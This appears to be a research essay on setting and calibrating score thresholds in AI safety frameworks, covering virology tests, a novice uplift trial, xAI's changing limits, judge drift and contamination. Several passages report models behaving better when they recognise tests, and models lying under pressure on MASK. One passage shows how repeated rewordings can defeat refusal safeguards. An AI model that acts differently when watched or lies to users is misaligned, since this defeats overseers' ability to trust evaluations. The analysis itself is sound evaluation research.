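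A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age and blood test results, to estimate the probability of an outcome such as kidney injury. Discrimination is the model's ability to give higher probabilities to patients who go on to have the outcome than to those who don't. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. For each possible cut-off in predicted risk, the curve plots the share of patients with the outcome who are above the cut-off against the share of patients without the outcome who are above it. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. It is 1 for perfect discrimination and 0.5 for guessing.

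The AUC is closely related to Kendall's tau. Across all pairs of one patient who had the outcome and one who didn't, 2 × AUC − 1 is the share the model orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. Like tau, the AUC ignores how far apart the two predictions in a pair are.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and what happens. Of the patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should have the outcome. Researchers often summarise calibration with two numbers, an intercept *a* and a slope *b*, by fitting the equation

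logit(*q*) = *a* + *b* × logit(*p*),

where *p* is the predicted risk, *q* is the actual rate among patients with that prediction, and logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logarithm of the odds. A perfectly calibrated model has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.

If the slope is 1 but the intercept is −0.69, the actual odds are half the predicted odds. A prediction of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, then corresponds to odds of 1 to 8, which is a risk of about 11%. If the intercept is 0 but the slope is 0.5, the predictions are too extreme. Patients with a predicted risk of 90% have an actual risk of 75%, and those with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk of 25%. (In practice, statisticians usually estimate the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, so that it shows whether the predictions are too high or too low overall.)

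Neither error changes the AUC, because the patients stay in the same order. But in the first case, a hospital that starts treatment at a predicted risk of 20% would be treating patients whose actual risk is 11%.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues documented this kind of failure in *Calibration Drift in Regression and Machine Learning Models for Acute Kidney Injury* (2017). They used admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 to build seven models that predict kidney injury during a hospital stay, then tested each model on the next nine years of admissions. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk, but they came to predict more kidney injury than occurred, mainly as the rate of injury changed. The error grew over the years for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network. A doctor with time to see only the ten patients at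 highest risk could have kept using any of the models, but one who acted on every patient above a fixed predicted risk would have needed to know that the same prediction now corresponded to a lower actual risk than in 2003.

Neither good calibration nor good discrimination guarantees the other. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her AUC is 0.5 because she never gives a wet day a higher chance than a dry one. A second forecaster says 2% before every wet day and 1% before every dry day. His AUC is 1, but anyone who follows his forecasts and carries an umbrella only when the chance of rain is above 10% will never have one when it rains.

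Discrimination corresponds to the rank-order validity of an AI evaluation, and calibration to its threshold calibration. The big practical difference is that a hospital sees thousands of patients and soon learns which of them had kidney injuries, whereas nobody can count how many models with a score of 60% went on to enable a biological attack. A developer that waited for such a count would defeat the purpose of the threshold. Developers therefore have to rely on expert judgement, or on experiments that stand in for the outcome.

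### How examiners set a pass mark

Professional examiners have a similar problem. A licensing body can't let unqualified nurses or pilots work for a few years to find out what exam score separates the safe from the unsafe. Many licensing bodies instead use the Angoff method, which the psychologist William Angoff described in a 1971 handbook chapter.

1. The examiners assemble a panel of judges who know the profession and the people entering it.
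2. The judges agree on a description of the borderline candidate, who is only just competent enough to pass.
3. For each question, every judge estimates the probability that a borderline candidate would answer correctly. Judges often do this by imagining 100 such candidates and estimating how many would get it right.
4. The examiners add up each judge's estimates to get that judge's pass mark, and average the pass marks across the panel.
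5. In many versions, the judges then discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did on the questions, and revise.

With three judges and four questions, the estimates might look like this.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Judge 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Judge 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

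The average total is 2.5 out of 4, so the pass mark is 62.5%. If the examiners replace an easy question with a harder one, the judges' estimates fall, and so does the pass mark. The method therefore partly addresses Glass's complaint about fixed pass marks.

The result still depends on the judges having the same borderline candidate in mind and being able to estimate how that candidate would do. Impara and Plake tested the second assumption in *Teachers' Ability to Estimate Item Difficulty* (1998) by asking 26 teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on the questions of a science test. The teachers were not very accurate about their pupils as a whole, and they were even less accurate about the borderline pupils.

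Judges would have less experience to draw on when setting a pass mark for an AI system. Nursing examiners have worked with many nurses who were only just competent, but nobody has seen a model known to be only just capable of helping a novice make a virus. Language models also fail some questions that people find easy and answer others that people find hard, so a judge's sense of difficulty may not apply to them. A panel could still use the Angoff method to make its reasoning explicit, but its pass mark would be based on guesses about an imaginary system, and checking those guesses would require an experiment.

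### The virology test

The Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, has become a common reference point for dangerous biological knowledge in AI systems. Its questions cover practical problems in a virology laboratory, and many include an image. Götting and colleagues introduced the test in 2025 and had expert virologists answer questions from their own areas of expertise. The experts averaged 22.1%.

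Models passed that average early on. The best scored 35.4% in January 2025, according to a draft risk framework from xAI, the developer of the Grok models. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, an unofficial tracker, lists 44% for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that runs the test, reports on its dashboard that frontier models have surpassed human experts and their scores are still rising. Models also exceed the expert average on a revised version of the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives that average as 21.1% on the questions without images.

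"Above expert" is a norm-referenced statement, which means it compares a model with a group of people on one set of questions rather than describing what the model can do. The size of the skill gap it represents depends on how the questions are marked. VCT questions are multiple-response, so a test taker has to select all the correct answers and gets no credit for selecting only some of them. Suppose each question has five statements, and an expert judges each one correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others. The expert then gets 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the questions right. A model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time gets 44% right, almost double the expert's score, although it is only ten percentage points more accurate on each statement.

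Even a precise measure of the difference would not settle what follows from it. The virologists who averaged 22.1% on the difficult written questions do this kind of work in laboratories. They also have manual skill, can recognise unhealthy cells, and have colleagues to ask. A model with twice their score has none of these and can only give advice, which somebody else must understand and carry out. The Beam report notes that the test measures neither laboratory work nor how much a model helps its users. A developer who treats 22.1% as a danger line is assuming that a model which matches the virologists' score can also pass their kind of practical ability on to a novice.

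### A trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that assumption directly. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to work with language models and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no protocols or instruction in biology. They had to work out for themselves what to do and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

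The tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless substitute. The main measure of success was completing three of them: keeping human cells alive through several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing virus particles. The models, which included o3, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Hong and colleagues chose them partly for their VCT scores and used them without the safety classifiers that would normally block such requests.

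Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the difference is well within what chance could produce.

Other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (*P* = 0.059), and they did so about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the main result, they also pooled the tasks and estimated that models raise the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). This analysis deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

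The trial is good evidence against the strongest reading of the danger line, which is that any model that outscores virologists turns novices into capable virologists. The participants had several such models for eight weeks, and very few finished. The models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, errors that novices would struggle to notice. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that test questions written in expert language may overstate a model's value to someone who doesn't know what to ask.

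But the trial doesn't show that the models made no difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, by the standard formula for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

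The planners had expected much higher rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. A separate survey of subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both groups greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed and how much the models would help. An Angoff panel would have to make the same kinds of judgement about a dangerous model.

The trial also can't show where a better threshold would be. Everyone in the group with models had access to the leading models of the time, so the result gives only one point on the curve relating VCT score to how much models help novices. Locating a threshold would take several groups, each with hundreds of participants and a model with a different score, say 20%, 40% or 60%. Models have also improved since the trial, and SecureBio has tested an unreleased one that scored higher on the VCT than any it had tested before. Hong and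 colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since users will become more skilled and developers will build better tools around the models.

A threshold also depends on who is using the model. The trial recruited novices, but someone with a few years of biology might gain much more from the same model, because they can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions. On the other hand, the laboratory came fully equipped and participants did the steps as separate tasks, so the trial left out much of what a real attempt would involve. A label such as "can help create a biological threat" doesn't specify the user or the conditions, and no score can be calibrated to it until someone specifies both.

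### xAI's thresholds

Most developers describe their thresholds in words, but xAI wrote numbers into its risk framework. Readers can follow those numbers through successive versions.

xAI's draft of February 2025 listed six benchmarks of dangerous knowledge or skill, each with a placeholder threshold and a reference score. For the VCT, the threshold was "X% (e.g. 15%)", and the reference scores were 22.1% for experts and 35.4% for the best models. For Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges, the example threshold was 30%, and the leading model's score was 35%. All six example thresholds were below their reference scores. The draft also stated that safeguards were adequate only if Grok's results were within the thresholds. xAI therefore probably meant the scores of a model with its safeguards switched on, which would score low by refusing to answer. But the draft doesn't make this clear,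 so a score of 14% on the VCT could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it refuses to answer.

xAI (2025) replaced the draft in August with a framework that still named the VCT and Cybench but attached no thresholds to them. It set two other limits as conditions for deployment. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries on an internal set of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI had developed with SecureBio. It also had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. In one MASK item, the model plays a marketing assistant at a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

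The version that xAI (2025) issued on 30 December kept both limits, although the harm they were supposed to guard against now began at a lower level. The August framework had focused on events with more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The December version adopted the definition of catastrophe in California's new law, which starts at the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

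xAI (2026) dropped both limits from the framework it put into effect on 30 June. The new framework contains no numerical threshold and names no benchmarks. It refers to risk tiers and safety margins without giving values, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

| Version | Virology Capabilities Test | Restricted queries answered | Dishonesty on MASK |
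|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 (draft) | example threshold of 15% | no limit | example limit of under 50% |
| August 2025 | named, no threshold | under 1 in 20 | under 1 in 2 |
| December 2025 | named, no threshold | under 1 in 20 | under 1 in 2 |
| June 2026 | not named | no limit | not named |

The 50% limit on MASK began as a placeholder in a draft and became a condition for deployment six months later, with no argument for that value in either document. xAI does defend the test itself, arguing that a tendency to deceive may raise the risk of losing control of a model, and that larger models may become more accurate without becoming more honest. Critics argue that MASK is a poor measure of that risk because it tests whether a model will lie when a user or operator asks it to, which has little to do with whether it pursues goals of its own. A model that was concealing such goals could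 also behave honestly whenever it suspected a test. xAI partly concedes this in the August framework, warning that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test.

The critics also find a 50% limit on lying far too lenient. Evasive answers and refusals don't count as lies, so a model can stay under the limit without being honest most of the time. In one set of results, Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases and answered honestly in only 14%, with evasions and similar responses making up the rest.

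The limit of 1 in 20 restricted queries is closer to the harm it concerns, since a refused request gives an attacker nothing. But the rate depends on how blatant the queries are, and the framework doesn't state whether it applies when users try to get around the safeguards. If each rewording of a request has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, someone who tries 14 rewordings has a better than even chance of success, and 45 rewordings raise it to 90%. Critics add that one reliable trick for bypassing the safeguards would make the average rate irrelevant, because an attacker could use it every time. In xAI's defence, the limit was only one of several protections. The company also described filters that block help with certain steps in making a weapon, and it had worked with outside experts to identify those steps.

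About a week after the August framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which exceeded the MASK limit with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to its model card. In the card, xAI argued that the model still posed a low risk because it was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous areas and because xAI expected people to use it for programming rather than as a general assistant. This is a reasonable argument about consequences, since a lie does less harm when it comes from a weaker model in a narrower role. The framework also allowed releases whose expected benefits outweighed the risks identified by a particular benchmark. But the limit itself made no exception for weak or specialised models, so either xAI had set it for the wrong quantity or it wasn't really a limit.

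Removing the numbers in June 2026 may have been an improvement, because a number without evidence behind it gives false precision, and a judgement that considers the reliability of each test could be better. xAI doesn't make this argument or mention the old limits in the new framework. Although the numbers were badly calibrated, outsiders could compare 71.9% with 50% and ask for an explanation, which they can't do with an overall judgement.

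### What developers say about acceptable risk

Calibrating a threshold also requires stating how much risk it should allow. A hospital can choose to treat at a 20% risk of kidney injury because it has weighed the harm of the injury against the harm of the treatment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) looked for similar statements when they scored the frameworks of twelve AI developers on 65 weighted criteria.

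Risk tolerance here means the maximum risk that a developer will accept, in terms of both probability and severity. Meta scored highest on this criterion, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and the rest scored below 10%. Some developers state a severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as at least the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But no developer says what probability of such an event it would accept, or shows in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together keep the remaining risk within a stated tolerance.

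The review has weaknesses. Its scores describe what companies have published, which may differ from what they do, and SaferAI, the organisation behind it, helped to write one of the twelve frameworks. Stelling and colleagues also report that no developer sets measurable thresholds for its safeguards, giving a maximum success rate for jailbreaks as an example of one. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 seems to be such a threshold, even if it is weak.

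Careful developers can still score low. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a framework would score if it matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion. It would get 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes tolerances and thresholds. They suggest that developers could borrow good governance from banks and nuclear power stations, but methods for analysing risks from advanced AI may not exist yet.

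xAI isn't the only company to have removed a number. Google DeepMind's second framework illustrated one threshold for AI that speeds up AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The third version requires only a substantial acceleration from historical rates. OpenAI has kept a figure for a similar risk. Its threshold is reached when progress equal to a new generation of models takes one fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. Such a threshold needs no inference from a benchmark score, because it describes the consequence itself. The drawback is that a developer can confirm it only after AI research has already been running five times as fast for months.

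## Why the order can hold while a threshold changes meaning

A developer that writes a threshold score into its safety framework will keep using that number while the test changes. The test's makers may correct questions, replace the judge or allow more computing time. Each change can alter how much skill a score of 60% represents without changing the order of models on the leaderboard.

### The argument

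Suppose that a system's score *S* at time *t* depends only on its underlying level:

*S* = *f*ₜ(θ).

The function *f*ₜ stands for everything about the test at that time, including its tasks, judge and harness. Suppose also that *f*ₜ is strictly increasing, so that a higher level always gives a higher score. Then, for any two systems *i* and *j*, *f*ₜ(θᵢ) is greater than *f*ₜ(θⱼ) exactly when θᵢ is greater than θⱼ. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (Cheng, 2026) states this as a proposition for scores without ties. Its one-line proof is that *f*ₜ preserves every comparison between two systems and therefore preserves the whole order.

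The same reasoning applies later with a different function, if that function is also strictly increasing. Kendall's tau, Spearman's correlation and any other statistic that uses only ranks therefore have the same value at both times.

A threshold *c* corresponds to the level at which the score reaches *c*. This level is *f*ₜ⁻¹(*c*), where *f*ₜ⁻¹ is the inverse function, which turns a score back into a level. The threshold drift since time 0 is

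drift = *f*ₜ⁻¹(*c*) − *f*₀⁻¹(*c*).

If the drift is positive, a system needs more real capability than before to reach the threshold. This is dangerous when the threshold triggers safeguards, because some models that would have triggered them before now score below it. When the threshold is a minimum score on a safety test, negative drift is dangerous instead, because some systems that would have failed before now pass.

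Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves their ranking unchanged, so a researcher who knew the exact order at both times couldn't tell whether the drift was zero or enormous.

### Five systems and a harder test

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates scores to capability with an S-shaped curve. A simple version is

*S* = 100/(1 + e^−(θ − *b*)),

where *b* is the difficulty of the test. A system whose level equals the difficulty scores 50. Suppose five systems have levels from 1 to 5, and the test's makers raise the difficulty from 3 to 4.

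| System | Level θ | Score when *b* = 3 | Score when *b* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 27 | 12 |
| C | 3 | 50 | 27 |
| D | 4 | 73 | 50 |
| E | 5 | 88 | 73 |

Both tests put all ten pairs in the right order, so tau is 1 for each. Solving the equation for θ gives the level that corresponds to a threshold *c*, which is θ = *b* + ln(*c*/(100 − *c*)). For a threshold of 70, the logarithm is 0.85, so the level is 3.85 on the old test and 4.85 on the new one, a drift of 1. System D's score falls from 73 to 50. If a developer adds safeguards at a score of 70, switching to the new test means D no longer needs them, although D hasn't changed.

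The drift can also differ between thresholds on the same test. The full formula in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* multiplies θ − *b* by a slope, α, which reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. The level behind a threshold is then *b* + ln(*c*/(100 − *c*))/α. Suppose *b* stays at 3, but the makers add some very easy and some very hard tasks, and the slope falls from 1 to 0.5. The level behind a score of 70 rises from 3.85 to 4.69, the level behind 50 stays at 3, and the level behind 30 falls from 2.15 to 1.31. A developer that checked only the threshold at 50 would find no drift and might wrongly assume that the other two had not drifted either.

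### Systems with mixed skills

The argument treats θ as a single number, but most tests draw on several skills. Suppose system P answers 80% of coding questions and 40% of biology questions correctly, while system Q answers 55% and 60%. If the two subjects have equal weight, P leads 60 to 57.5. If the test's makers add biology questions until biology makes up 70% of the test, Q leads 58.5 to 52.

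The threshold also becomes ambiguous. A system can score 60 on the equally weighted test with 80% in coding and 40% in biology, or with 40% in coding and 80% in biology. A safety team worried about biological weapons would regard those two systems very differently.

*AI Cartography* tests how well a single ability explains the results of more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models. A statistical model with one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than one with the general ability alone (AUC 0.95 versus 0.90). The study also found that as models grow, they can improve on one benchmark while getting worse on another.

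In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a single capability estimate for each model explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. But Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Replacing some of an index's coding tasks with image tasks would therefore favour Gemini models, and could change the order of two closely ranked models even if neither had changed.

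### Help that only some systems get

The same function *f*ₜ must also apply to every system. In practice, a system may gain or lose points for reasons of its own, which we can write as

*S*ᵢ = *f*ₜ(θᵢ) + *d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ is the extra amount for system *i*. Suppose *i* is really better than *j*. The worse system overtakes it only if

*d*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ > *f*ₜ(θᵢ) − *f*ₜ(θⱼ),

that is, if its extra help exceeds the gap that the difference in level would have produced. Help that is the same for everyone cancels out of the left-hand side. It moves the threshold but leaves the order alone.

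*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports results that fit this account. The study covered eight benchmarks on which AI agents do tasks such as programming and web navigation. It used some agents' results to choose a subset of tasks, then used that subset to predict other agents' scores and ranks on the full benchmark. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the average Spearman correlation between predicted and actual ranks was between 0.90 and 0.96 for every way Ndzomga divided the agents.

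Predictions of the scores themselves were much less dependable. They explained 90% of the variation when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time, but 65% when the held-out agents all used a harness missing from the earlier data. On one web-navigation benchmark, the predictions for a new harness were worse than guessing the average score for every agent, yet the rank correlation was still above 0.90.

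Ndzomga suggests that a new harness changes a score *x* to roughly α*x* + β, plus an error for each agent. The ranking holds if α is positive and the errors are small. The scores themselves stay about the same only if α is also close to 1 and β close to 0. This is plausible, though the study doesn't test it directly. Ndzomga also argues that a good harness can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one, but models of similar strength can still switch places. With new harnesses, tau averaged 0.80, so about one pair in ten was in the wrong order, most likely pairs with close scores.

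Contamination also helps some models more than others. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) divides the effect of contamination into a uniform part, which raises all scores, and a differential part, which changes the order. Among 47 publicly released models, the effect was largely uniform, and the order rarely changed.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) shows how the size of the gap matters. It compares three versions of the same small model: one trained on 15,000 clean examples, one on 1.2 million clean examples, and one on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the questions from six benchmarks.

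| Benchmark | 15,000 clean examples | Clean examples plus test questions | 1.2 million clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva Math | 34.0 | 44.5 | 37.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 62.5 |

The contaminated model scored 10 to 11 points higher than the first clean model on both of these mathematics tests. On Minerva Math, the far larger set of clean examples added only 3.5 points, so the contaminated model ranked first. On AIME 2024, the larger set added 33 points, so the model with more clean examples ranked first, as it should have.

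*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a more serious case among four recent base models (models that have not yet had the final training that turns them into assistants). It recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmark entries, giving no credit for questions that showed signs of having leaked. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from first place, at 85.17, to last, at 68.55. Five of the six pairs of models changed order, which makes tau −0.67. The four original averages were within about seven points of one another, and ERNIE's fell by nearly 17.

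The adjusted ranking may not be the true one, because the method gives a model no credit for leaked questions it might have solved anyway. ERNIE's adjusted score on HumanEval, a set of basic programming problems, was 3.66%, which is surely too low for a model of its kind. The original ranking isn't good evidence of the true order either, because it depended on leaked questions. The study also reports that contamination has recently worsened and spread to base models, so the reassuring result for the 47 earlier models may not hold for newer ones.

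On safety tests, a system may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. When the experimenters suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was being tested, covert misbehaviour increased, and when they introduced such reasoning, it decreased. Suppose one model misbehaves 10% of the time and never recognises tests. Another misbehaves 20% of the time, but it recognises four tests in five and never misbehaves in those. Their measured rates would be 10% and 4%, so the worse model would look safer. It would also pass a 5% limit, even though its real rate is four times that.

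Correcting for this would be difficult. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several ways of measuring test recognition in openly available models, and only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was statistically significant. A model that seems unaware by one measure may be quite aware by another, so no single adjustment would restore the correct ranking.

### Scores near the top and bottom of the scale

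The S-shaped curve never stops rising, so the more able system always has the higher expected score, but a test with a limited number of questions may not show that order reliably. In the example with *b* at 3, systems D and E score 73 and 88. On a much easier test with *b* at 0, they would score 98.2 and 99.3 on average. If that test had 100 independent questions, E would fail to finish ahead of D about one time in three.

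*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* uses "saturation" only when the leading systems are statistically tied and close to the highest score anyone could expect. It calls a tie further down the scale "stagnation". The distinction matters because a harder test can help with saturation, whereas a tie in the middle of the scale may mean that the systems really are equally good or that the test needs more questions. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that a saturated test may still work as a coarse filter.

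Tests that are too hard have the same problem at the other end of the scale. A task gives the most information about a system's level when the system has an even chance of solving it. In item response theory, the information from one task is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.01 when *p* is 1%. When Ndzomga ranked agents on only the hardest tasks, the average Spearman correlation with the full ranking was 0.64, compared with 0.91 for tasks that 30% to 70% of past attempts had solved.

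Thresholds near the top of the scale are also very sensitive to small changes. On the easy test with *b* at 0, raising a threshold from 50 to 51 raises the corresponding level by 0.04, while raising it from 98 to 99 raises the level by 0.70. Correcting the answer to one question in a hundred could therefore greatly change the level that a threshold of 98 represents, even though no one's score moves by more than one point.

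### Causes of drift

Some changes to a test meet all the conditions for keeping the order, and others break at least one. The table gives the usual result for six kinds of change.

| What changes | Does the order stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Yes, if the new tasks need the same mix of skills and no system has had special practice |
| Judge | Only if the new judge is stricter or more lenient in the same way for every system |
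| Harness or computing budget | Only if all systems benefit alike, or the gaps between them are large |
| Reference group | Yes |
| Estimated scale | Yes for a new zero or unit, but not always for a new estimate from new data |
| The world outside the test | Yes for capability, but perhaps not for harm |

**Tasks.** In the five-system example, harder tasks of the same kind replace the original ones. Correcting faulty questions has less predictable effects, because a faulty question may have lowered some systems' scores more than others'. METR's revision of its task suite, which the next section examines, combined several changes.

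**Judge.** The simplest change is to tell the judge to mark more strictly. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this by keeping the same judge and 0-to-4 scale, but telling the judge to reserve 4 for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Replacing the language model that acts as judge can change scores much more.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a judge that assesses qualities such as soundness and novelty, combines these assessments using weights and an offset, and converts the result into a score with a strictly increasing function. Changing the offset moves every score in the same direction and keeps the order, but changing the weights can reverse the order of two pieces of work. If the final function becomes flat, different pieces of work get the same score.

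One study compared older and newer versions of three judges on machine learning research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient than the old one by about a third of a standard deviation. The rank correlation (tau) between the old and new versions was 0.61 for Qwen, 0.51 for Gemma and 0.18 for Mistral. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each one. A threshold just below that score would have passed almost every proposal.

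Some of the disagreement was random. When the same version scored the proposals twice, tau was mostly between 0.68 and 0.82, but only 0.34 for the older Mistral judge. Still, for all three judges, the old and new versions agreed less with each other than either did with itself. Newer versions weren't consistently stricter, so a developer can't tell from the release date whether scores will rise or fall. They may not be better judges either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy between successive releases of the MiniMax model, and no single judge did best on every dataset.

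These taus concern individual pieces of work. A system's benchmark score averages many answers, so errors unrelated to which system wrote an answer will largely cancel out. But if a new judge prefers a particular style and one system writes that way more than others, the effect of that preference will not cancel out. A developer would need to compare systems under both judges to learn which effect is larger.

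Scores can depend on the harness or computing budget, as with the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses in the next section. Even a change that sounds neutral, such as giving every system more attempts, can alter the order. Suppose one system always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance on every task. With one attempt per task, the first leads by 50% to 40%. With three independent attempts, if one success is enough, the first still scores 50%, but the second scores 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%.

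**Reference group.** Adding strong models to the comparison raises the score a system needs for a norm-referenced grade such as "better than the median model". The existing systems' raw scores don't change, so their order stays the same.

**Estimated scale.** Indices that combine several benchmarks have no natural zero or unit. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does dividing every capability and difficulty by a positive number and multiplying every slope by that number. The paper therefore fixes the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and o3 has 2.51. If the zero were set at a benchmark one unit harder, they would have 1.65 and 1.51. The order would be the same, but both models would be below a threshold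 of 2 instead of above it.

Adding new benchmarks or models to the data is different, because it can move the estimates for existing models by different amounts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) acknowledges that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses this method, depend on the benchmarks and models included, and might also depend on the harness and computing budget. It discusses a threshold on the rate of progress rather than the level, which is affected by changing the unit but not by moving the zero. Neither change would affect a threshold set at, say, twice the previous rate, as long as both rates came from the same version of the index.

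**The world outside the test.** A threshold's label can become false even if the test stays the same. The level behind a score of 60% is then unchanged, and the drift formula gives zero. But a label such as "can help a novice" links that level to a consequence, which requires a second function, *h*ₜ(θ), for the harm that a system at level θ makes possible. The harm at the threshold is *h*ₜ(*f*ₜ⁻¹(*c*)), which can change when either function does, so threshold calibration can fail without any threshold drift. For example, the same advice enables less harm if companies that make DNA to order screen their customers more carefully, and more harm if laboratory robots become cheap.

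In interviews for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), makers of safety benchmarks acknowledged that changes in the data and in the concepts a benchmark measures can make it less valid. Only one reported responding with regular updates.

### Correcting a judge's scores

When a strictly increasing change to the scores moves a threshold without affecting the order, a strictly increasing correction can move it back. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 ways of adjusting a judge's scores to match human ratings. The study used five datasets of written answers and four main judges, including GPT-5, with all ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers fitted each correction on some of the answers and tested it on others.

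Their preferred method, quantile matching, gives each of the judge's scores the human score at the same position in the distribution. Suppose the judge gives 3 or less to 20% of answers, while people give 2 or less to 20%. The judge's 3 then becomes a 2. The formula is

*g*(*j*) = *F*ₕ⁻¹(*F*ⱼ(*j*)),

where *F*ⱼ(*j*) is the share of the judge's scores at or below *j*, and *F*ₕ⁻¹ finds the human score with the same share at or below it.

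Fourteen of the 17 methods significantly reduced the judges' errors. With quantile matching, the median error fell by 31%, from about 0.77 points to 0.53. But the median rank correlations with human ratings were the same before and after correction, at 0.494 for Spearman's measure and 0.450 for tau. Methods that never reverse the order of two scores, including quantile matching, can change these correlations only by creating ties. Other methods could have changed the order, so their result is more informative. They too seem to have corrected the judges' scale without making the judges better at telling good answers from bad ones.

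Subasic and colleagues ranked answers rather than AI systems, so their correlations don't show how well a corrected judge would order a leaderboard. A correction can also fail if the change it is meant to undo affected the order. Zhang and Yang fitted a straight line to convert the old Qwen judge's scores into the new one's, which removed most of the difference between the averages. But the line accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how far individual proposals had moved, so a proposal near a threshold could still land on the wrong side of it.

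## The same systems scored twice

Evaluators sometimes score the same AI systems on two versions of a test, which shows how changing the test affects their rank order and whether they meet a fixed threshold. METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI system can complete, is an unusually detailed example because METR has published estimates from before and after a major revision.

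### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people as they do them. The shortest tasks, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take a few seconds. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours. A task's length is normally the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it.

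An AI system then attempts the tasks, usually several times each, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))).

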